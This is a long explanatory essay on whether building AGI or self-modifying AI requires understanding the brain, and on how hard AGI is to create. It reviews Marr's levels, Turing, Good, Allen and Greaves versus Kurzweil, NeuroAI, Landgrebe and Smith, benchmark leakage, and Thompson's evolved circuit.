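# Does building a self-modifying AI require understanding the human brain, and how hard is AGI to create?

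## What is being asked, and which terms does the answer turn on?

Some people think neuroscience must explain how the brain thinks before anyone can build a machine with general intelligence that can improve its own design. Others think engineering, learning from data and what psychologists already know about the mind are enough. The two sides also disagree about how hard such a machine is to create, and several researchers have tried to quantify the difficulty, starting from the brain's computing power or from evolution.

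Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a lower bar in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), where "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

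A self-modifying AI changes the code, training or structure that produces its own behaviour. The extreme case is the "seed AI", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. A milder case of self-modification is the human brain. In a message that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted on a mailing list, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that the brain's low-level learning algorithms stay fixed and the changes happen above them.

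People often use "the AI" to mean either a learning algorithm or a trained model. The learning algorithm is a short procedure that takes an example, measures the error, adjusts some numbers to reduce it, and repeats. The trained model is the large set of learned values that results. An engineer can understand every line of the algorithm without knowing why a particular value in the model came out as it did. So the claim "we understand how it works" may be true only of the algorithm. "Understanding the brain" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean explaining a newborn's capacity to learn or an adult's store of learned connections.

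A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine does per second, measures how powerful the machine is. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Total FLOP measures how much work a job takes, and training compute is the total used to train a model.

### Three things that "understanding the brain" can mean

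Distinguishing between levels of description removes much of the confusion. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, listed four "nearly independent" levels at which one has to describe the nervous system. He later reduced them to three, which became standard.

At the top level, face recognition is the task of getting from the light that falls on the retina to a name, which must be the same whether the person is in sun or shade, smiling or scowling. A theory at this level states the input, the required output, and the facts about the world that make the task possible, but it need not mention neurons. One such fact is that the bones of a face keep their proportions when the expression changes.

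The level below the task is the procedure that performs it. One procedure for recognizing a face measures the distances between eyes, nose and mouth and looks them up in a stored list. Another compares the whole picture with remembered pictures. The two procedures fail under different conditions, which experimenters can use to find out which one people use. A brain algorithm is the procedure by which the brain computes something, as distinct from the cells that carry it out.

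The tissue itself makes up the bottom level: which cells take part, how they connect, when they fire.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, as Marr's own work on depth perception illustrates. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes in 1976 and a different one in 1979, without changing their theory of the task. Experiments on human perception counted against the first algorithm as an account of the brain and supported something like the second.

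This matters for the dispute because some levels take much more work to understand than others. A complete wiring diagram of the brain would not by itself reveal the procedure, and an engineer can meet the demands of the task with a procedure that no brain uses. "AGI requires an understanding of the brain" is therefore at least three claims, and someone may accept one and reject the others. *Marr's three levels*, a re-evaluation in the journal *Minds and Machines*, objects to this scheme because the word "level" conflates two separate shifts, one in how fine-grained a description is and one in the function that a part serves in its context. The objection is fair, but the rough division is enough to distinguish the three claims.

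### Four routes, and what each one costs

People have proposed four broad ways to build AGI. They differ mainly in how much the builders must know and how much computing power they need.

| Route | What the builders must know | What the computers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the brain and rebuild it | The brain's algorithms, at least for the abilities that matter | Enough to run those algorithms, perhaps less than the tissue itself uses |
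| Copy a brain without understanding it | The tissue: which details matter, how the cells connect, how each kind of cell responds | Enough to simulate all of that detail, including any that does no useful work |
| Build from scratch | A design that works, whether from theory or from trial and error | Enough to run the design, plus the training compute if it learns |
| Search for a design automatically | How to generate candidates and how to tell a better one from a worse one | Enough to run and test every candidate, failures included |

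A successful copy of the second kind is a brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. An AI is built "from scratch" if nobody copied its design from a brain, even if its designers drew on brain research.

Machine learning belongs partly to two rows of the table. People write the learning algorithm, so it is partly building from scratch, but a computer then searches for the trained model's parameter values. In an automatic search for a design, the computer also searches for the learning algorithm, as evolution did. Chalmers divides the options slightly differently, into emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. He doubts that direct programming will succeed and leaves the other three open.

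Knowledge and computing can to some extent replace each other, and most of the disagreement is about how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Rebuilding the brain takes the most science, so its prospects depend on whether neuroscience speeds up or runs into what some critics call a "complexity brake", in which each discovery exposes more that needs explaining. Blind search is the other extreme, where builders who do not know how intelligence works have to make up for it with more FLOP. In the 2008 exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky granted that evolving an AI would work eventually, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. He offered these figures for rhetorical effect and gave no calculation.

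### Bounds, and the difference between running and finding

Most attempts to measure the difficulty of AGI produce a bound. Suppose a family wants to know how many van loads it will take to move out of a flat. Their neighbours moved much the same furniture out of an identical flat in six loads, so six loads are enough, and six is an upper bound. The wardrobe fills one van and the piano fills another, so the move needs at least two loads, and two is a lower bound. The true minimum is from two to six, inclusive.

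A single success establishes an upper bound, but a lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible way of doing the job, including ways nobody has thought of. Failed attempts do not establish a lower bound. For example, a family that tried to move in three loads and gave up may just have packed badly. Chalmers acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. That record was a reason for caution about forecasts, but it did not establish a lower bound.

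A bound on the difficulty of AGI could apply to running an intelligent program or to finding one. Running it requires computation at some rate, naturally measured in FLOP/s. Finding it requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, and years of human design work. A program can be hard to find even if it is easy to run, just as a recipe that takes an hour to follow may have taken many failed attempts to invent. If a computer can do what a working human brain does, then the brain shows that some amount of hardware is enough to run a program of human ability. We can't infer from this how long anyone would have to search for that program.

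Forecasters who extrapolate from hardware tend to treat the computing power needed to run an AGI as a measure of how hard it is to find the right software. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", kept the two separate. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected the software to take many false starts, with self-aware machines arriving only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Chalmers likewise called software the biggest bottleneck.

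### How the question arose

Alan Turing had already separated the two costs in 1950. Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 to do well in the imitation game, his test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough. The trouble was the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years, if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. (Sixty workers, fifty years and a thousand digits a day come to about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, so he was pricing the whole store, filled by hand.)

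He proposed to avoid this labour by writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would have to write only a short program. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

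In later vocabulary, Turing was proposing that people find a learning algorithm by guided trial and error and use it to train a model they do not fully understand. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also asked how a machine could modify its own rules if fixed rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

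Turing acknowledged that he had little evidence for his plan. He had taught one child machine a few things, but with a method too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. But the plan took very little from neuroscience beyond a rough figure for storage.

The statistician I. J. Good was less willing to leave the brain out. Good (1962) thought that programming might not be enough and that engineers might have to build machines with something like the brain's structure, including random-looking networks. Three years later, he published the argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and those machines could do the same. Good (1965) added a condition that people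 who cite the argument seldom mention, which is that nobody could design the first such machine without a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, "or both". This wording allows for a theory of thinking that leaves out the physical brain. Good himself also worked on a theory of how groups of neurons hold meanings and memories.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the processing power of computers with that of the brain in 1988 and 1998, and hardware became a regular part of the discussion. By then much of the argument had moved to email. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, debated the singularity on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. That month Yudkowsky announced a half-finished design for a self-enhancing AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). The economist Robin Hanson asked him why an isolated program should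 find a long run of easy improvements, when growth elsewhere comes mostly from many small ones. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that progress in complex systems is marked by breakthroughs and bottlenecks, and that an intelligence that optimises itself has no precedent in nature.

In the mailing-list exchanges of 1999, contributors openly debated the brain's role in building AI. In March, Brown (1999) suggested that an AI modelled closely on the brain would be hard to improve because its design would lack the internal simplicity of a well-ordered program. In July, Eugene Leitl proposed letting a large parallel computer evolve code that was good at mutating code. Yudkowsky (1999) thought this far too simple, replying that if intelligence came that easily, rats would be sentient. Leitl (1999) countered that he had described only a framework in which an AI might emerge, and that it would still need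 a good plan for getting started. By September, he had taken a stronger position. Leitl (1999) wrote that hand-coded AI would never become relevant, and that nobody needs to understand the mind to produce one, since evolution produced minds without understanding anything.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject at length on a shared blog in late 2008. They mainly discussed how fast an AI could improve itself, but they also disagreed about what its builders would have to know. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of intelligence, which he distinguished from a theory of the brain, much as people who want to fly need the concept of aerodynamic lift but don't need to copy a bird. Hanson said he best understood the scenario of whole-brain emulation, which does copy the brain. He warned against counting on deep insights, because some systems may be "just a mass of details" and can only be mastered by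 mastering those details.

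## Why do some hold that the brain must be understood first?

Hanson's worry about systems that people can master only detail by detail also appears in the best-known argument for putting brain science first. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in response to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves allowed that this might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time.

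### The complexity brake

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) and the reading notes *Existential risk from AI* reprint long passages of the essay. Its argument has four steps:

1. Better hardware is not enough. Running today's software faster would not produce a superhuman intelligence, so someone has to write much smarter software.
2. Nobody can write that software without a prior scientific understanding of human cognition.
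3. That science has barely begun, so finishing it by 2045 would take a massive acceleration.
4. The acceleration will not come, because the brain gets harder to understand the more we learn about it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Vinge and Chalmers both thought that software would be the harder part.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Allen and Greaves defended less than its wording suggests. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the essay premise by premise and finds three possible ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves rejected duplication because a scan shows the brain's parts without showing how they behave. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared it to simulating a bird's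 flight from a diagram of its anatomy. They rejected building from scratch because AI research was far from the goal, showed no exponential improvement and faced the same growing complexity as neuroscience.

They conclude that brain science must come first by ruling out the alternatives. They ruled out building AI from scratch using a 2011 forecast of how fast AI research would move, which could turn out wrong even if no one learns anything new about the brain.

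Allen and Greaves called the fourth step the "complexity brake". They described a science in which each layer of explanation uncovers another that needs its own specialists and theories. Unlike a computer chip, which repeats one kind of transistor billions of times, the brain has circuits that were each refined individually by evolution and the environment, they wrote, and closer inspection keeps revealing more variation. They added that big conceptual advances arrive irregularly and sometimes force a field to rethink what it had considered settled.

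The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted this passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the same was true of cancer research and macroeconomics. One reader objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there. Both descriptions of Newton are reasonable, which suggests that it is hard to tell from a few famous cases whether growing complexity is slowing a science.

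Another problem is that the evidence for the brake is about tissue, namely how circuits vary and how finely evolution has shaped them. The software needs a theory of *cognition*, which in Marr's terms is a theory of the task or of the procedure that performs it. Neurons could vary endlessly while carrying out a procedure that is fairly simple to state. Or the procedure could be as messy as the tissue, in which case Allen and Greaves would be right, but we can't tell which from the variation alone.

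They also did not measure anything. AI Impacts objected that slow progress and a long way to go are not enough to determine whether a field will reach its goal by a given date. Determining that would require comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast each is moving. A historian of science could look for the brake by counting the research hours each new advance in neuroscience took and checking whether the number keeps rising. Even a steep rise would only slow neuroscience down, and whether it also delays AGI depends on the second step of the argument.

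### Which premise Kurzweil's reply reaches

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it. The extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* contain his more substantial points.

Kurzweil began by defending his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the power and price-performance of information technology improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves had said that such laws only describe the past and "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his law with thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. When a particular technology runs out, as vacuum tubes did, research shifts to its successor. These are decent replies about hardware, but they leave open whether understanding of the brain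 improves in a similar way, and nobody has a price-performance measure for understanding.

In reply to the complexity brake, Kurzweil argued that separate designs for every neural circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the genome contains the brain's design, and he put that design at only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the genome must specify repeating patterns. He thought the cortex contained about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms built on much the same plan.

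This works against the claim that evolution specified each circuit, but less well against what Allen and Greaves wrote, because they credited evolution "and environmental factors". Kurzweil conceded that experience adds a great deal of information to a brain, but replied that it does the same for an AI. That is a good answer if AI researchers need to understand only the learning algorithm and can leave the rest to training. Even then, a short design can be hard to discover. The size of the genome limits how long the description of a newborn's brain has to be, but we can infer little from it about how many years scientists will need to find and understand that description. A narrower objection, made on the blog that reprinted the exchange, is that some of Kurzweil's evidence for repetition came from the cerebellum, whose regular structure may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

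Kurzweil mainly attacked the brake and said little about the second step. He denied wanting to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In his plan, researchers would study how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they learned to design AI. He also mentioned in passing that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". That remark directly contradicts the second step, and it is the point Allen and Greaves most needed to answer, but Kurzweil did not develop it.

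Two other writers disputed the second step on different grounds. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, Hanson noted that Kurzweil and his critics agreed that copying a brain would require understanding it. Hanson shared the critics' pessimism about brain science, which he expected to be a "long slow road", so he favoured emulation, which he thought would require much less understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, likewise argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

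### What neuroscience might still supply

A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that AGI may be possible without brain science but the brain is the best place to look for whatever AI still lacks. Its supporters disagree about what that is.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and a large group of co-authors made the case in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), which *Nature Communications* published the following year. "NeuroAI" is research that joins neuroscience and AI. Zador and his co-authors argue that AI has concentrated on language and games, which are either unique to humans or especially well developed in them, and has neglected the abilities that all animals inherited from over 500 million years of evolution. These abilities let an animal move through the world and cope with situations it has never met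 in quite the same form.

Zador and his co-authors proposed an "embodied Turing test" to measure the gap. It compares how an artificial animal and its living counterpart interact with the physical world, whereas Turing's imitation game tests typed conversation. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would have to move through trees.

A machine's failure on this test would show that it lacks some ability, but not that neuroscience is needed to supply it. That depends on how the first machine to pass is built. If engineers built it by training a large network on video and simulated practice, with no new ideas from the brain, neuroscience would not have supplied the missing ability. The NeuroAI proposal also appeals to history, noting that the researchers whose early work led to today's AI were mainly trying to understand how brains compute. That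 is some reason to fund more such work, but weaker evidence that the next idea will come from neuroscience, since a field may start from an analogy and later stop needing it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI lacks *innate structure*. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a learning system should start out with ways of representing objects, places, paths and causes, and with the ability to apply a rule to a variable. For example, a child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs can add it to a verb she has just heard for the first time. Marcus's example of overlooked innate structure was AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that became very strong at chess and Go by playing itself. Its engineers had given it the rules of each game and a method for searching ahead through possible moves, although people described it as learning from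 a blank slate.

Marcus's argument is about the inductive bias of a learning method, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. One way to test it is to build the proposed structure into one of two systems and give both the same small amount of experience. If Marcus is right, the structured system should do better on unfamiliar cases. DeepMind in effect ran a partial test of this sort with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned its own model of how each game worked but kept the built-in search. One of the two things Marcus pointed to therefore turned out to be learnable, at least in board games. A structured system might also do better only when data are scarce, which would make innate structure useful but not necessary. Marcus also draws his list of structures mostly from psychology, so someone could accept all of it without studying neurons.

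Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, argued with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in 2016 that the brain optimises many cost functions (the measures of error that a learning algorithm tries to reduce), which vary between regions and change as a child develops. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025, Marblestone said that AI researchers had paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do. A language model starts with one simple objective, predicting the next piece of text, whereas evolution may have equipped the brain with many specialised signals that steer what its general-purpose learning machinery learns and when. For example, an inborn circuit that responds crudely to faces could reward a baby for looking at people long before the baby knows what a person is.

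This would require fairly little of neuroscience. Researchers would have to find the circuits that issue rewards, which are older and smaller than the cortex, but they would not have to read an adult's memories out of the cortex's connections. Marblestone wants detailed maps of the brain's wiring and cell types partly for this purpose. The maps could show that such circuits exist. To find out whether AI needs them, researchers would have to build similar signals into an artificial learner and see whether it learns more from the same experience. If it does not, the circuits may have served needs that only animals have, such as eating and mating.

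Other recent proposals draw on biology more generally. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that high benchmark scores have not reliably led to real-world success, and looks to natural intelligence for new mechanisms in both software and chips. The US National Science Foundation held a workshop on such ideas in August 2025, and the participants wrote it up as *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026).

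None of these tests checks whether a machine works internally as a brain does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose one that does. To pass, a model must match behaviour, and its internal activity must differ from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from one another. The test assesses whether something is a good model of the brain, and Feather and colleagues do not claim that the brain is the upper limit of intelligence. But if a machine matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks and its internal activity looked nothing like theirs, that would show that intelligence of that kind does not depend on working as a brain does.

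### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Allen and Greaves thought the necessary science would be slow, but Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think it will never arrive. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is impossible because it requires a model of a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model.

Proponents of this view observe that a computer runs algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. They argue that human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, exchanges energy with its environment, depends on context, and has no fixed set of states that can be listed in advance. Mathematics can describe it only partially and for limited purposes. Without an adequate model of the system, they conclude,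 no amount of computing power will reproduce its behaviour.

The formal part of the argument is about *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging across all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate what happens when a process is not ergodic, using a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6.

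Averaged over many players, a round multiplies wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the group's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many wins as losses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so she loses about 5% a round. If four players start with £100 each and get the four possible results of two tosses, they finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the expected value is about 131 times the stake, while the typical player has about half a per cent of hers left.

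Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning algorithm reduces the average error on its training examples. That average reliably predicts future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. If a non-ergodic process generates the cases, they argue, future cases will differ from the sample, so even excellent training results don't guarantee good performance later. Since they regard people and their surroundings as non-ergodic, they conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

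Landgrebe and Smith's strongest arguments answer two common objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can provably approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems behind this claim assume a fixed function and prove only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The second objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They claim that the model is unobtainable, which a proof that some computation exists does not refute, but they do not claim that the mind is non-physical.

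### Does the argument work?

AGI may not need a model of the human organism, because it is defined by results, as a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program beats grandmasters without containing a model of any grandmaster. Predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday may well require a hopelessly detailed model of her and everyone she meets. Giving competent legal advice does not, since two good lawyers who have lived different lives will give it in different words. Landgrebe and Smith mistakenly infer that the second task requires such a model because the first does.

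Proponents could instead argue from the environment. A lawyer's clients and courts keep changing, so a machine that replaces her must cope with a non-ergodic world even if it need not imitate a human. This is a better argument, but its proponents must explain how people manage, since everybody learns from a limited and unrepresentative sample. A woman who learned to drive in a quiet town has no guarantee that her habits will work in the traffic of Naples, but she usually gets through it. A difference between past and future cases therefore doesn't by itself rule out learned competence.

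Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They are also materialists, so they accept that a physical object made of cells does what they say no machine can do. Non-ergodicity therefore cannot be the whole obstacle. They also need the premise that the brain does this in some way no program could match, and their theorem about averages does not establish it. As Leitl said in 1999, evolution produced brains without having a mathematical model of them. To show that engineers can never find an equivalent by design or by search, Landgrebe and Smith would need an argument that covers every possible program, including programs that work nothing like a brain.

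The inference from training to failure has a similar gap. Learning theory doesn't guarantee success once the distribution shifts, but that doesn't make failure certain. Whether a particular system fails depends on what it learned and on how the new cases differ from the old ones. Non-ergodicity and distribution shift are also separate problems. For example, weather measurements taken only in July are a poor basis for predicting January's weather, even if the climate is ergodic.

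The gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model and exploit. It is simple to program, and a learner who watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and work out how to play. If the rules let her stake only a quarter of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. Her wealth then grows by a factor of about 1.006 a round, and after a hundred rounds she would typically have nearly twice what she started with. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection and say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. But then the obstacle is complexity, and the formal account of ergodicity supports their argument much less than they claim.

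The rest of their paper warns about benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies report scores, and the general warning is sound. Test questions leak into training data. They cite research in which commercial models could guess wrong answers that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. They also cite OpenAI's audit of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined, all of which a strong model had often failed. Some of those flaws made the tests reject correct programs, though, which lowers scores.

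Landgrebe and Smith mainly contrast SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer and harder programming tasks built to limit leakage. Leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro, while comparable models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of the gap reflects difficulty. They say the 23% dates from the benchmark's release in 2025, but they give no later score. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

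Suppose the newer score of 80.3% and the 30% share of broken tasks apply to the same set of tasks, and that the model got credit for every broken one. The remaining 50.3 points must then come from the 70% of tasks that were sound, so the model passed at least roughly 72% of those. Some of the rise since release could still come from leakage, because a benchmark becomes easier to leak the longer people use it. But the low score no longer supports the claim that models collapse on programming tasks built to resist leakage.

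Landgrebe and Smith do not base their impossibility claim on benchmarks, and they acknowledge that a broken test cannot show that an ability is absent. They also predict that machines will be unable to cope with what is new if testers keep renewing their questions, hold them back from training and prevent developers from tuning to them. Repeated failures on such tests would fit their view without proving it, since they claim that no machine will *ever* succeed. So far the results do not look like the failure they predict. By their own account, models still perform measurably, if more modestly, on tests designed to resist leakage.

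## Why do others hold that no theory of the brain is needed?

Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every program that works unlike a brain. Many people who build AI expect to succeed with such a program, and their most common comparison is with flight.

### Aircraft do not flap

People built aeroplanes without first having to explain a bird's muscles and feathers. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, applied this lesson to AI after a panel discussion in New York. His cautionary example was Clément Ader, a nineteenth-century French engineer who modelled his steam-powered flying machines on bats. Ader got off the ground but could barely control his machine, and people remember the Wright brothers instead.

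Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, told the panel that engineers should take inspiration from biology without copying it. Robitzski added that a brain is full of mechanisms it needs to assemble itself in the womb and repair itself throughout life. A machine that people build can leave those mechanisms out.

The Wright brothers studied birds, but they also needed aerodynamics. Wilbur Wright thought that buzzards recovered their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built wings that the pilot could twist. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured model wings of many shapes. Anyone who uses the analogy between flight and AI therefore has to say what plays the part of aerodynamics for intelligence.

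Aerodynamics showed the Wrights what any wing must achieve, whether a bird's or an airplane's, and gave them a cheap way to compare designs. Probability theory and decision theory might do the first of these for AI. They specify how far evidence should shift a reasoner's beliefs, and which action is best given its beliefs and goals, whatever the reasoner is made of. But they offer little guidance on how to do this with limited computation, which is most of the engineering problem.

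Machine learning has a good equivalent of the wind tunnel for comparing designs. A researcher trains two designs on the same examples, measures their errors on examples that neither has seen, and keeps the better one without having to know why it is better. The Wright brothers worked in much the same way. They relied on measurements and a partial theory, because physicists developed most of the mathematical theory of lift in the two decades after the first flights.

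The analogy is therefore a decent argument against waiting for a complete theory of intelligence, and a stronger one against waiting for a theory of the brain. It is weakest on measurement, because lift is a single quantity that can be measured with a balance, while nobody has agreed on a single measure of general intelligence. A design can score best on the test examples and still lack something the test left out. LeCun himself said in 2017 that researchers had "no idea" how to get machines to learn about the physical world as babies do.

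### Function without mechanism

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues more precisely that builders need what Marr would call the task and the procedure, but not the biological details of how the brain carries them out. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he uses "brain-inspired" for a machine that copies or reinvents the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures.

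One of Byrnes's examples is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Biologists have its full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades. They still can't fully explain how it works, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, whose references he had not checked. But the cluster produces a rhythm, and a programmer can do that in a single line of code. Byrnes argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and why it helps, and write ordinary code that does the same, however bizarre the original mechanism.

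He takes the idea that mechanisms can be this bizarre partly from an electronics experiment. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson let a computer search for such a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. He used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's cells, and a string of 1,800 binary digits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

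The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the waves, as Thompson acknowledged, but he provided none. Each cell responds within about five nanoseconds, and even the faster tone takes twenty thousand times that long to complete a cycle. The search went as follows:

1. The computer generated fifty random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how far its average output voltage differed between the tones.
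3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other forty-nine, giving higher-scoring parents more offspring, often splicing two parents together and flipping 2.7 digits per string on average.
4. It repeated the second and third steps for 5,000 generations.

At five seconds a test, that comes to about two weeks of continuous testing, during which Thompson worked on a different project. The best of the random circuits put out 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the only fault was some rapid flickering on one tone, and after about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no errors.

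He then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of the hundred. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the popular account to which Byrnes links, gives the number of working cells as 37 and reports that the circuit failed if any one of the unconnected cells was disabled. In Thompson's own report, however, some of those cells made only a small difference.

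Thompson and a colleague later explained much of the circuit, including the unconnected cells, which altered delays on nearby signals. They could not explain how the circuit measured time. It seemed completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, its output reflected how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. The two guessed that a charge built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon.

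The circuit fits Byrnes's argument well. The person who had made it possible struggled to explain its mechanism, even with the whole device on his bench, but its function can be stated in one sentence, and any engineer with a clock could reproduce it. Brains also came from a selection process that didn't require tidy mechanisms, and people can't probe a living brain nearly as freely as a circuit.

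Thompson, however, chose the circuit's function before the search began. Neuroscientists don't start out knowing what each part of the cortex computes, and finding that out may be most of the work. To write the code, a programmer needs to know what the parts do. "It learns language and invents technology" describes the whole person, and "whatever makes this animal learn so quickly" is too vague to program from.

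Some useful functions, such as recognising a friend's face, are also enormously complicated because they draw on years of experience. Byrnes can answer this much as Turing did with his child machine. In the comments on his post, he said that AGI builders mostly want the learning algorithm rather than the learned content and the innate behaviours. He thinks the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, runs a fairly uniform learning procedure, and that anything it does to learn better must help for a reason we can understand.

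Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates inborn responses. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499 could have survived without there being a neat explanation of what it is for. He therefore claims that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm, if understanding the worm means accounting for every quirk that might have helped it reproduce. A commenter objected that this compares two different kinds of understanding, and Byrnes agreed that the worm is obviously easier to understand by the same standard.

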